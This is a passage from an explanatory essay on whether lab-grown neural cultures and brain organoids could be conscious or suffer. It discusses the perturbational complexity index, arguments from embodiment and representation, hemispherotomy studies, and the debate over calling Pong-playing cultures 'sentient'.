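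Barrett and colleagues call such measures proxies and object when other researchers call them approximations. An approximation has a limit on how wrong it can be, as when engineers plot a rocket's path using Newton's theory of gravity instead of Einstein's. Using a proxy is more like judging how well a country's people live by its economic output.

### From a pulse to a number

The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013 to detect consciousness in patients who can't respond. It has five steps:

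1. Pulse. A magnetic coil held against the head briefly stimulates one part of the cortex. Researchers repeat the pulse many times.
2. Record. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the response over the next 300 milliseconds, and software estimates where in the cortex it came from.
3. Simplify. A statistical test turns the response into a table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever and whenever the pulse clearly changed the activity.
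4. Compress. An algorithm of the kind used to shrink computer files counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the table.
5. Normalise. Researchers divide this count by the count expected for a random table of the same size with the same share of ones.

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the formula for the last two steps:

PCI = C ÷ (L × H ÷ log₂ L)

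C is the number of distinct patterns and L is the number of entries in the table. H is 1 when half the entries are ones and falls as the shares of ones and zeros become less equal. For example, a table of 60 electrodes by 100 time steps has 6,000 entries. If half are ones, a random table would have about 478 distinct patterns, so a response with 100 would score 0.21. Researchers usually stimulate several places and keep the highest score, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* explains.

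A brain gets a low score if the response stays close to the place of the pulse, which suggests that the regions aren't interacting much. It also gets a low score if the response spreads widely but looks the same everywhere, so that a few patterns describe all of it. A high score requires many regions to respond, each in its own way. This connects the score to IIT, which holds that an experience is both unified and specific.

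In the 2013 study, healthy people who were awake scored between 0.44 and 0.67. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness. Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the threshold at 0.31 in 2016, using 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. The threshold classified all 150 correctly and identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious.

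The index measures more than whether people respond to their surroundings. It falls in dreamless sleep and under most anaesthetics but, according to *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness*, stays high in dreaming sleep and under ketamine, when people don't respond but can have vivid dreams or hallucinations. It also works in rats. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* found that it fell sharply when the animals were anaesthetised.

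These results are impressive evidence for the index but much weaker evidence for IIT. Barrett and colleagues note that the same results also fit workspace theory, and that such proxies reflect at most two of the six properties IIT starts from.

### The index in cultured neurons

In 2018 the philosopher Andrea Lavazza and Massimini proposed using the index on organoids. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, a later paper by Lavazza, explains that the index doesn't depend on behaviour or on processing sensory information, so in principle it could work on tissue capable of neither. Electrodes touching the tissue would replace the coil and the scalp recording.

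Massimini was also part of a team that measured the index in flat cultures. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) grew nine cultures of rat cortical neurons on 60-channel arrays. They delivered 120 pulses at each of two places, five seconds apart, before and after adding carbachol, a drug that imitates a chemical that helps keep the brain awake. Untreated cultures tend to fire in slow, synchronised bursts, rather like a brain in deep sleep, and the drug broke up these bursts.

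The team wanted to know whether "waking" a culture would raise its complexity, as it does in a brain. They didn't expect to find out whether the cultures were conscious.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Complexity of spontaneous activity in cultures, after carbachol | about +130% |
| PCI in cultures, after carbachol | +22%, or +11% without one outlier |
| PCI in slices of cortex, after similar drugs | about +80% |
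| PCI in humans, from dreamless sleep to waking | about +100% |

The 11% rise was not statistically significant. When the team recalculated the index from slower electrical signals instead of spikes, it rose only from 0.207 to 0.214. Colombi and colleagues suggest that a culture lacks the wiring to produce a complex response, however excitable its neurons are. Neurons scattered over a chip connect more or less at random, whereas a slice of cortex keeps some of its original circuits.

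The difference between PCI and the complexity of spontaneous activity matters for biocomputers because spontaneous activity is much easier to record. The drug made the neurons fire more independently, so their spontaneous activity looked complex, as radio static does. But their responses to the pulses showed that they still didn't interact in complex ways.

Organoids are harder to test than flat cultures because electrodes can't reach most of their cells. In 2023 Owen and colleagues still treated a PCI for organoids as a future possibility that depended on technology not yet available. When Nadimi and colleagues stimulated organoids, the cells fired almost all at once. Such a response compresses well, so it should get a low score. An assembloid with connections in both directions might score higher.

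*Beyond mimicry* proposes extending the index to digital and neuromorphic systems as well as organoids. In a chatbot, the "pulse" could be a random change to some of its internal values. A functionalist might find the result informative, but anyone who accepts IIT should ignore it. IIT concerns physical causes, and software could respond in complex ways while running on a chip with hardly any integrated information.

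### Organoid waves and premature babies

Before anyone had tried to perturb organoids in this way, a comparison with babies had convinced some people that organoids might be close to consciousness. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids Model Early Human Brain Network*, recorded the spontaneous activity of human cortical organoids every week for about ten months. At two months, the organoids were mostly silent, with a burst of firing roughly every 20 seconds. From about four months, a second wave of firing followed the first within half a second, and the bursts developed a rhythm of two or three cycles a second. By ten months, the bursts came at irregular intervals. Simpler balls of neurons did not develop this rhythm, so growing neurons in a sphere is not enough to produce it.

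The team then trained a program to estimate the age of premature babies from features of their EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record from the scalp. Discover magazine reported that the program could also estimate the age of the organoids, although it was trained without any organoid data. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* says that the program found no significant differences between the two sets of patterns, but adds that this doesn't make the two brains the same. Even with that qualification, the description overstates the result. The program was trained to estimate age, not to tell organoids from babies, so its success shows that some features change with age in a similar way in both.

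The adult brain waves most like the organoids' bursts are delta waves, which occur in deep sleep and unconsciousness, according to Discover. Steven Laureys, a neurologist who studies unresponsive patients, and others told Scientific American that the resemblance to premature babies' brain activity could be a coincidence. Some researchers also doubt that this activity is complex enough for consciousness. If it isn't, even a perfect match would be little evidence that organoids are conscious.

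Later work supports the developmental claim more than any claim about consciousness. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* cites further evidence that the activity of six-month-old organoids resembles that of a fetus in mid to late pregnancy. Other recordings have found ordered sequences of firing in human organoids and in slices of newborn mouse cortex, but not in flat cultures of separated neurons. An organoid seems to inherit some organisation that a flat culture lacks. But all of this activity is spontaneous, and Colombi and colleagues' experiment shows how little spontaneous activity can reveal about the way neurons interact.

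### No known threshold for a dish

Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing the values from cultures with those from humans, and their own data show why. After the drug, the score of one culture of rat neurons rose from 0.22 to 0.35. In a patient, that rise would be a move from the vegetative range into the minimally conscious range, but nobody knows what it means in a culture. The human threshold comes from scalp recordings of a whole brain, while the culture's score comes from spikes recorded by a patch of electrodes less than two millimetres wide.

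Anyone who relies on a test needs to know how often it misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms. Researchers could count both for the PCI in humans because people reported whether they had been conscious. No culture or organoid has ever reported anything, so researchers have no samples known to be conscious or unconscious against which to check the results.

This uncertainty affects what a high reading would mean. If p is the probability that a culture is conscious before the test, s is the share of conscious cultures that get a high reading, and f is the share of unconscious cultures that do, then:

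P(conscious, given a high reading) = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a culture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being conscious, and a conscious culture has a 95% chance of getting a high reading. If half of all unconscious cultures also get high readings, a high reading raises the probability of consciousness to about 0.02%. If 5% of them do, it rises to 0.19%, and if 1 in 10,000 does, it rises to 49%. Nobody knows this false-positive rate for cultures in a dish, so the same reading could be almost uninformative or a reason to stop the experiment.

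A low reading is no easier to interpret. Casarotto's threshold separates states of the adult human brain, whose simplest experiences may still be far richer than the simplest experience possible. A culture that felt only constant discomfort might respond to a pulse very simply and so score low.

Nine of the 43 vegetative patients whom Casarotto and colleagues tested scored above the index's threshold. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or their scores may have been false positives. The first possibility is worth taking seriously because these patients have human brains that used to be conscious, and because the index is reliable in other people with brain injuries, but neither reason applies to an organoid.

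It would help to extend the index gradually, from humans to other mammals and then to simpler animals, checking at each stage whether it still agrees with behaviour and with the effects of anaesthetics. The results in rats are a start. But organoids never behave at all, so gradual extension wouldn't reach them, and researchers would have to apply the index without this check in the case where people most want an answer. They could instead choose a threshold based on a theory, but the result would persuade only those who already accept the theory. Seth told Scientific American that confidence in such a case depends on which theory one believes, and called this "a circularity".

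For now, the main evidence that organoids aren't conscious comes from their structure. *Human brain organoid code of conduct* (Hoppe, Habib and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an adapted PCI may be useful in future, but also cites a panel of the US National Academies that thought it "extremely unlikely" that organoids would have awareness or pain in the foreseeable future. If an organoid scored above 0.31, it would be reasonable to doubt the index before doubting the panel's judgement. The score would still be a reason to look more closely at the organoid's wiring, which is what the index is best at revealing.

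### What other theories would look for

Owen and colleagues examined what would be a sign of consciousness in an organoid under three theories: IIT, workspace theory and the temporal circuit hypothesis. According to the third, consciousness depends on the brain moving back and forth between two networks, one active when people think about themselves and the other when they attend to their surroundings. Under anaesthesia, each network becomes active less often. To be conscious under this hypothesis, an organoid would need two systems with similar functions and a way to switch between them. An isolated organoid has no sense organs, and it is unclear whether it has a self to represent.

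Familiar signs of consciousness and brain function lose their meaning outside a human body. Workspace theorists treat the P300, a brain wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, as a sign that information has become widely available in the brain, but a similar wave in an organoid might have a different cause. Neuroscientists also learn what a brain region does largely by observing the person. They learned that one part of the cortex helps to produce speech by studying people who can speak and people who lost speech after an injury. An organoid with the same types of cell has no speech to produce, so the label "language area" would describe its origin and not its function.

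Owen and colleagues don't try to settle whether organoids are conscious, but Owen has since become more sceptical. Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*, an interview from December 2025, contrasts two views of consciousness. On the first, consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, so an organoid with the right pattern would be conscious. On the second, it is a capacity of a subject, such as a whole person, who uses a brain to exercise it. If organoids are only parts and never subjects, they can't be conscious on this second view, whatever their PCI.

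Owen still told Undark that people should worry far more about organoids than about AI, because organoids have more in common with human brains, but that they should worry far more about human fetuses than about organoids. The comparison with AI relies on resemblance, as Schneider's argument does, and has the same weakness. The comparison with fetuses is stronger, because a fetus is part of a process known to produce conscious subjects. But the view that only subjects can be conscious is hard to apply without a way to tell when tissue has become a subject, and Owen and colleagues had already called that an "immensely complex task".

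## Whether neural tissue without a body can be conscious

Every brain known to be conscious grew inside a body, and an organoid in a dish doesn't have one. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, argue that this makes organoids implausible candidates for consciousness. Because a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness and none has general support, they look for conditions that proponents of most theories would accept. They propose that a conscious system must have, or have once had, a body and must be able to use representations.

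The paper's conclusion covers only "disembodied" organoids, which receive no sensory input and control no movement. It doesn't cover organoids in animals' brains, assembloids with sensory or motor tissue, or organoids connected to a robot or computer. According to the paper, such systems might meet both conditions, though whether they were conscious would be a further question. A biocomputer that runs in a closed loop is one of these systems, so the paper is evidence about a CL1 only if the loop doesn't count as a body.

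### A history of having a body

Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli make a stronger claim about bodies than Croxford and Bayne do. They compare a disembodied brain to a disembodied stomach, which isn't digesting anything even if it goes through all its usual internal states. On their view, conscious perception is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings, so an isolated organoid can't have it. Croxford and Bayne consider this theory of perception too controversial to rely on, and doubt that it extends to dreams and thoughts.

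They want an argument that also works for people who think consciousness depends only on what happens inside the head. Identity theorists, for example, hold that a pain simply is a certain pattern of brain activity. They might seem bound to take organoids seriously, but Croxford and Bayne argue otherwise:

1. Only some brain activity supports consciousness. Neurons remain active during seizures and dreamless sleep, generally without any experience.
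2. The only brains known to have the right kind of activity belong to organisms with a history of sensing and acting.
3. This history helps to build the brain, because signals from the body and senses strengthen some connections and eliminate others.
4. An isolated organoid has no such history.
5. It is therefore very unlikely to develop the kind of activity that supports consciousness.

Dreams seem to be a counterexample to the view that consciousness requires interaction with the world, since a sleeping brain produces vivid experiences with little input. Croxford and Bayne reply that a dreaming brain has already interacted with the world for years. They also argue that although electrically stimulating one area of a person's cortex can make them see a face, there is no evidence that the same piece of cortex would produce any experience in a petri dish.

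The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people recognise consciousness mainly by what bodies do and so would have missed any consciousness in a brain without a body. The third premise has better support. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten have permanent difficulty with fine detail and shape, while people who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as surgeons remove them. But the first group can still see, so the lack of early input changed their visual experience without eliminating it. They also had the rest of their bodies throughout. This is good evidence that an organoid's experience, if it had any, would be very unlike a person's, but much weaker evidence that an organoid would have none.

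### Signals that nothing uses

The representation argument doesn't depend on how brains develop:

1. "Only representational systems are candidates for being conscious." Workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories all assume this, and disagree about what has to happen to a representation to make it conscious.
2. A physical pattern is a representation only if something uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone or something treats it as a word.
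3. An isolated organoid is very unlikely to contain anything that uses its activity in this way.
4. It is therefore not a plausible candidate for consciousness.

Part of a person's cortex contains a map of the body. One might object that matching tissue in an organoid gets its meaning from the human brain, and so could represent a hand even though the organoid has none. Croxford and Bayne reply that a 3D-printed model of the map would have the same layout but represent nothing unless someone used it. They also doubt that the map would mature properly without signals from a body.

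The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning have suggested that, if Merker's midbrain theory is right, there would be reason to suspect that an organoid with a working midbrain was conscious. Croxford and Bayne reply that the midbrain matters in Merker's theory only because it combines information about an animal's needs and surroundings, and that isolated tissue has neither.

This argument is harder to resist than the one from embodiment, at least for present organoids. A future organoid might contain its own user of signals if activity in one region guided activity in another. Croxford and Bayne can't rule this out but doubt that it would happen without outside input. They add that anyone who accepts the first premise should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars than about isolated organoids. Functionalists rank them similarly, but the argument doesn't require functionalism.

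Identity theorists and supporters of IIT avoid the argument by rejecting its first premise. Croxford and Bayne reply that such theories also allow consciousness in things like thermostats, so they give no special reason to worry about organoids. This is a fair reply to IIT but not to identity theory, which ties consciousness to brain states. Biological naturalists can avoid the argument in a similar way if they think the right activity in neurons is enough for consciousness, whether or not it represents anything. For identity theorists and these biological naturalists, the case against organoid consciousness depends on the embodiment argument, which has weaker support.

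### Islands of awareness

Bayne has also helped make the case that consciousness might survive without a body. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini considered whether there could be an "island of awareness", a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't affect movement.

Some patients come close to being brains without bodies. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can move little more than their eyes. Ketamine can block signals from both the body and the outside world while causing vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the most severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation, and doctors can mistake their condition for brain death. Some of those who recovered remember being vividly conscious. A brain can therefore stay conscious with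 very little current input or output, but all these patients had already had a lifetime of both.

A brain outside its body would be more completely isolated. Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell functions for several hours. They found no brain-wide electrical activity, but the solution they circulated through the brains contained a substance that suppresses it. A similar experiment without that substance might show whether a brain that once had a body can be conscious without one.

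Organoids raise the separate question of whether something that has never had a body can be conscious. Bayne and his co-authors leave this open. Organoids have never interacted with the world, which may count against their being conscious, but they also haven't suffered the damage that death or surgery does to a brain.

The question divides biological naturalists too. Seth thinks that, if his view is right, having a body in an environment is probably very important for consciousness and may be necessary. He still finds it conceivable that consciousness is biological but requires neither a body nor an environment, which is why he calls organoids a test case. But nobody yet has a validated way to tell whether an organoid is conscious.

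### Cortex that surgeons have disconnected

Some children with severe epilepsy have an operation called a hemispherotomy, in which surgeons disconnect a damaged part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. The disconnected part stays in place and keeps its blood supply. It is almost completely isolated, but far larger and better organised than any organoid.

Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* describes scans of 26 people who had one brain hemisphere surgically disconnected up to 19 years earlier. All seven of the brain's core networks still seemed active in the disconnected hemisphere, including one associated with daydreaming. However, these networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so they aren't good evidence of consciousness.

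Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded brain waves from ten awake children before the operation and between 6 and 36 months after it. They measured how the power of the signal, P, changes with its frequency, f:

P(f) ∝ f^β

The exponent β describes how the power of the brain's electrical activity changes with frequency. If β is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power, and if β is −3, it cuts the power to an eighth, so slow waves dominate. β becomes more negative in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, but not during dreams under ketamine, when people are conscious.

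In the disconnected cortex, β became more negative after surgery in all ten children. Nine of the ten values fell outside the range for awake children in a comparison group, and their average was between the averages for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. On the other side of the brain, β stayed close to the waking range. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is absent or reduced.

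The qualification matters because people woken from this kind of sleep report dreams 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the study. Massimini, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that slow waves are not a "watertight" sign of unconsciousness, and they can also appear during psychedelic experiences.

This cortex was connected to a body for years, so it meets Croxford and Bayne's condition, yet it is probably unconscious, or less conscious than a waking brain. A history of having a body may therefore be necessary for consciousness, but it isn't enough. Colombo and colleagues think the slow waves come mainly from the loss of input from deeper brain structures. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other hemisphere, but it kept its input from those deeper structures and showed no significant slowing.

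Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, gives a related reason for scepticism about current organoids. They have no functioning brainstem, and people generally agree that a brain-dead human isn't sentient. But in brain death the cortex has usually stopped working too. The surgical cases are better evidence about the deeper structures, because in those cases the disconnected cortex is alive and active.

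A biocomputer's electrodes also supply input, so it matters what the deeper structures contribute. According to Bayne and colleagues, these structures may only activate the cortex, or their activity may itself be part of consciousness. If they only activate the cortex, drugs or electrical pulses might replace them. Colombi and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would not be enough for a flat culture, since a drug that broke up its sleep-like bursts barely made its responses more complex. An organoid with more of the cortex's wiring might respond differently.

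Size may also matter. In animals, a piece of isolated cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres produces a burst of activity every 10 to 33 seconds, while a piece measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produces continuous slow waves. Trujillo and colleagues' two-month-old organoids produced a burst about every 20 seconds, similar to the smaller piece, although they later developed faster rhythms.

### Whether a game counts as a body

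In *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022), two of whom work at Cortical Labs, describe cultures in a closed loop as "embodied". If that description is accurate in Croxford and Bayne's sense of the word, their embodiment argument no longer counts against consciousness in Cortical Labs' cultures.

The loop does give the neurons' activity consequences. In Pong, moving the paddle changed which electrode signalled the ball's position, and in the food-finding task, turning changed the next smell signal. A robot's sensor could produce the same pulses, so it makes no difference to the cells that these worlds are simulated. Seth accepts that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be enough too.

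Croxford and Bayne's arguments still apply almost fully to the organoids that helped to identify Braille letters, because those organoids received no feedback. Customers write their own programs for rented organoids, so the same tissue could be almost disembodied under one program and part of a feedback loop under another.

But the embodiment argument requires more than consequences. It requires a history of interaction that shapes the tissue as it develops, and existing experiments provide very little of this. The cells grow first and then play in short sessions, and DishBrain's cultures seemed to start again each time. In the food-finding task, each step gave the culture one of three smell signals and one of two kinds of feedback. The most it could learn about its world per step was:

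log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 ≈ 2.6 bits

Over 150 steps, that is about 390 bits, enough to store a sentence of roughly 50 characters. Even if the task ran continuously for 100 days at its fastest speed, the total would be less than half a megabyte. A baby's brain receives signals from its eyes, skin, muscles and organs at once, for years. Engineers could build much richer loops and start them earlier, so this is a limit of present experiments, not of simulated worlds in general.

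There is some evidence that even a simple game affects how a neural culture behaves. *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, by Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues, discusses criticality, a balance between ordered and disordered activity that some researchers have linked to consciousness. Flat cultures came close to criticality, especially while they received structured information from a game. Kagan and colleagues conclude that criticality alone can't be a sign of consciousness, because such simple networks can produce it. This is reasonable, but the result also suggests that a crude feedback loop can make a culture's activity more like an embodied brain's in one respect, at least while the game is running.

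A loop also weakens the representation argument. In Pong, the culture's signals were used, but mostly by the software, which treated spikes as commands. The food-finding cultures had to do more, because their decoder was fixed. In a very weak sense, the cells at the edge of the array were using the signal from the middle to choose a direction. Croxford and Bayne's standard for representation isn't high, since they count laptops as clearly representational. Their argument no longer rules out consciousness in a culture that meets this standard, but it doesn't rule it out in a laptop either.

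### Who keeps the culture alive

A game gives the neurons no role in keeping themselves alive as a group. Each neuron maintains its own membrane and makes its own components, whether in a dish or in a brain. An animal's nervous system also keeps the whole animal alive by finding food, avoiding danger and adjusting processes such as breathing. If it fails, its neurons die with the rest of the body.

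In a biocomputer, machines and technicians do this second job. The "food" in the grid has no nutritional value, and a culture that never finds any can receive the same nutrient fluid as one that finds it every time. Kagan, Duc and colleagues compare the complexity of flat cultures to that of hydrozoans, the group of simple animals that includes Hydra. A Hydra has far fewer neurons than a CL1, but it catches its own prey and pulls back when touched, so it does more to keep itself alive than any existing biocomputer.

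Depending on a machine doesn't by itself rule out consciousness. A completely paralysed patient may need a ventilator and a feeding tube and still be fully conscious. But the patient's brain has spent years regulating a body and usually still regulates parts of it, while a neural culture has never regulated anything beyond its own cells.

Seth finds this difference reassuring because he ties conscious experience to the regulation of a living body. He also distinguishes goals that arise within an organism from goals that someone else imposes, and finding virtual food is the experimenter's goal.

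One of Seth's more speculative ideas makes this less certain. He wonders whether there is a minimal "ground state" of consciousness, a formless feeling of being alive. If that feeling came from the self-maintenance of individual cells, it wouldn't matter who changed the fluid. But he introduces the idea while discussing how brains perceive and regulate bodies, so he more likely means that the feeling requires a body too.

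The difference is not reassuring on Lane's account, in which the voltage across a cell's membrane is a basis for feeling, because a neuron has this voltage whether an animal or a pump feeds it. His account might imply that a dish contains a huge number of tiny, separate feelings rather than one subject, unless something joined them. The chemical signalling that Block considers and the resemblance to brain tissue that concerns Schneider are also the same whatever supplies the nutrients.

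On Godfrey-Smith's account, the game the culture plays matters more than the pump that feeds it. Brain rhythms don't depend on who feeds the cells, but the game's closed loop provides a little of the sensing and acting that he thinks a point of view requires. A richer virtual world could therefore increase his concern even if the culture were kept alive in the same way. On Seth's view, it would make much less difference, because nothing in the virtual world affects the culture's survival.

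Engineers could let a culture regulate its own life support by giving it signals about its temperature, acidity and nutrient supply, and letting its activity control the heater and pump. None of the experiments described so far did this. The control loop could be simple, since an ordinary thermostat already senses temperature and controls a heater. Seth notes that a robot could also really regulate its energy and repair needs, although it wouldn't continually produce its own components as a living cell does. A culture that controlled its own life support would do both. On his view, it would be a more serious candidate for consciousness than a culture that had become much better at Pong.

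## Whether training signals could feel bad to a neural culture

When a culture playing Pong missed the ball, the software sent it four seconds of random electrical pulses. The cultures played slightly better by the end of a session. If someone trained a dog this way, people would ask whether the pulses hurt. The question is harder to ask about neurons in a dish, partly because the researchers had already called the cultures "sentient" without meaning that they could feel.

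### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took the definition from a 2020 paper led by Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle and co-authored the Pong paper. The 2020 paper explicitly excludes subjective experience from the definition. Kagan and colleagues added that a sentient system must learn how it and the world affect each other, and infer from its input when to act. These criteria are broad enough that a robot vacuum cleaner that learned the layout of a flat would arguably meet them.

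Thirty researchers published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* in the same journal (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended what they called a widespread negative reaction among scientists and questioned the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had already told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were interesting but "simple" circuit responses.

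The Pong team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". They explained that in the free energy literature, "surprise" means the improbability of an input and a "belief" is a probability distribution, and that they meant "sentience" as a technical term of the same kind. They denied overselling the work but agreed that the field needs clearer language. They proposed that papers include glossaries and that researchers eventually agree on standard definitions.

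Their defence is reasonable for a specialist who reads the whole paper, but not for someone who sees only the title. Using "surprise" as a technical term does little harm because nobody decides how to treat a system by asking whether it is surprised, but people do decide that by asking whether it is sentient.

Some of the team's later work with ethicists is more careful. In *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) again call for agreed terms and write that performing a function isn't enough to show that a system is conscious. They also discuss the view that moral status depends on "evaluative sophistication", the capacity for a wide range of good and bad experiences. On that view, learning to play a game would not by itself give a culture moral status.

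Researchers still use the word "sentience" in different ways. Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), in *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, use it for the biological capacity to form feelings, which a system can have before it feels anything. They think organoids would probably develop this capacity if they received suitable patterns of stimulation for long enough. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some definitions are broad enough to include plants. Calling an organoid sentient might therefore mean that it responds to stimuli, could come to feel something, or already does.

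### Unpredictability as a penalty

The Pong team chose random pulses as the penalty because, under the free energy principle, neurons should come to avoid unpredictable input. Suppose each random pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes. The surprise of one pulse is then:

−ln(1/8) ≈ 2.1

At five pulses a second, a four-second penalty contains 20 pulses. Their total surprise is about 42, even if their timing is regular. The signal after a hit is the same every time, so its surprise should fall towards zero as the culture adapts.

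To check whether this was happening, the team measured the entropy, or disorder, of the cultures' activity as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after the random pulses and didn't change at matching times when the cultures were resting, which fits the theory. The follow-up experiment fits it less well. Entropy per spike was even higher in the cultures that received silence after a miss, yet those cultures failed to improve. If surprise trained the cultures, silence should have worked at least as well as the random pulses. The measure may be misleading, though, since dividing by the number of spikes could exaggerate the entropy of a quiet culture.

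A simpler mechanism could also explain the learning. The random pulses after a miss may disturb the connections between neurons more than the regular burst after a hit does. A culture that kept missing would then keep changing until its connections let it hit the ball more often, and after that it would change less. It would appear to avoid the pulses without having any preference about them.

### The argument from the designers' own theory

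*Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) accepts the free energy principle for the sake of argument and examines what it implies about suffering. It draws on a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Mark Solms developed from the principle, partly with Friston. According to Solms, moving away from a "homeostatic settling point" increases uncertainty and feels bad, while returning to it feels good. If this is right and the culture is conscious, the random pulses might feel bad because they are unpredictable, which is also what makes them useful for training.

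The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed four conditions for suffering, which Milford and colleagues apply to the Pong cultures:

1. **Consciousness.** They doubt that a million neurons are complex enough, but think a more advanced system very possibly could be.
2. **A self-model.** The system must experience the suffering as its own. They leave this open, but think a rudimentary self-model is worth considering because such models seem to help organisms adapt, and the cultures adapted.
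3. **Negative valence.** The system must have preferences that events can frustrate, and the frustration must feel bad. On Solms's theory, prediction errors feel bad.
4. **No distance from the feeling.** The system must be unable to detach itself from the experience. They think evolution has rarely produced this ability, so the use of human neurons gives no reason to expect it.

Milford and colleagues conclude that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering but is compatible with it. They call for strict limits on such research until people agree on how to detect consciousness and how much suffering to accept.

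The argument has some force against Friston, who helped develop both the training method and the theory of feeling, but less against the rest of the team, because researchers can use the free energy principle to design a training signal without accepting what Solms added to it. Adaptation is also weak evidence of a self-model, since bacteria adapt to their surroundings too.

The biggest difficulty concerns valence. Solms writes about homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as body temperature within safe limits, and a missed ball doesn't threaten any quantity that the culture as a whole regulates. Milford and colleagues treat the feedback after hits and misses as information about the culture's internal state, but it reaches the cells through electrodes, just as the ball's position does. They could reply that neurons regulate their own firing rates and that the random pulses after a miss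 disturb this regulation. But the burst after a hit might disturb it too, since it used all eight electrodes at 20 times the rate of the random pulses.

Surprise and unpleasantness don't always go together in people either. An unexpected gift can be pleasant, and chronic back pain can be predictable and still hurt.

### Preferences as expectations

Friston's theory can account for the back pain. In *The sentient organoid?*, a short comment on the organoid intelligence programme, Friston (2023) treats a system's preferences as part of what its internal model expects. An animal whose model expects a healthy body would keep registering an injury as an error for as long as the injury lasted.

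This makes a system's initial expectations important. Evolution has shaped what animals expect, but Friston leaves open whether an organoid can learn the causal structure of its world from nothing or needs some built-in expectations to start from. A culture may have none about electrical pulses. A random pulse could then violate only the expectations it had formed during a few minutes of play, which would be a much weaker basis for suffering than an animal's expectation of staying alive.

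Friston calls organoids potential "sentient artefacts", but his comment doesn't discuss whether they could suffer. It applies the same mathematics to cells, organoids and brains, so the mathematics alone can't show which of them feel anything when a prediction fails.

### From avoiding to disliking

Phenol, once a common disinfectant, attracts the bacterium *E. coli* but repels one kind of *Salmonella*. Few people would conclude that one enjoys phenol and the other dislikes it. *Neurobiological emergentism* argues that single-celled organisms can sense their surroundings without being sentient. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, by contrast, takes a view close to biopsychism and counts even a bacterium's avoidance of toxins as a basic form of sentience.

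Living human neurons can also produce avoidance without any feeling. After a complete spinal cord injury, a person's leg may still pull away from a pinprick the person can't feel. In their paper with the ethicists, Kagan and colleagues give the example of blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they can't see. The leg reflex is the closer comparison because it is a protective response to something harmful.

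Avoidance is still good evidence of dislike in a dog, because the dog also cries out, guards the sore place and stays away from where it got hurt. A neural culture that avoids a signal shows none of these other signs.

### Other rewards and penalties

Experimenters can train neurons with random pulses, but *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* explains that they can also make patterned stimulation depend on performance. The pulses that trained organoids to balance a pole look like a punishment because they came only when performance had dropped.

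But those organoids probably didn't learn because they disliked the pulses. If they had, pulses to random neurons should have worked about as well as pulses to the neurons the algorithm chose. In the fairer comparison, random pulses led to proficiency only about a fifth as often, so the chosen pulses probably worked by changing particular connections. The chosen pulses could still have been unpleasant, but the learning isn't evidence that they were.

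An experimenter could also deliver dopamine as a reward, for instance by using light to free it from a molecule that keeps it inactive. This would not necessarily feel good to the culture. Some dopamine cells in fruit flies signal punishment, and rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food but still make the facial movements that usually indicate enjoyment when they taste sugar. Dopamine seems to have more to do with learning and motivation than with pleasure. In a flat culture, it might change how connections strengthen without reaching any circuit for pleasure. It might do more in the assembloids that *Recreating the human brain* describes, which join cortical and striatal tissue. In a brain, the pathway between these regions helps control motivated behaviour and decisions.

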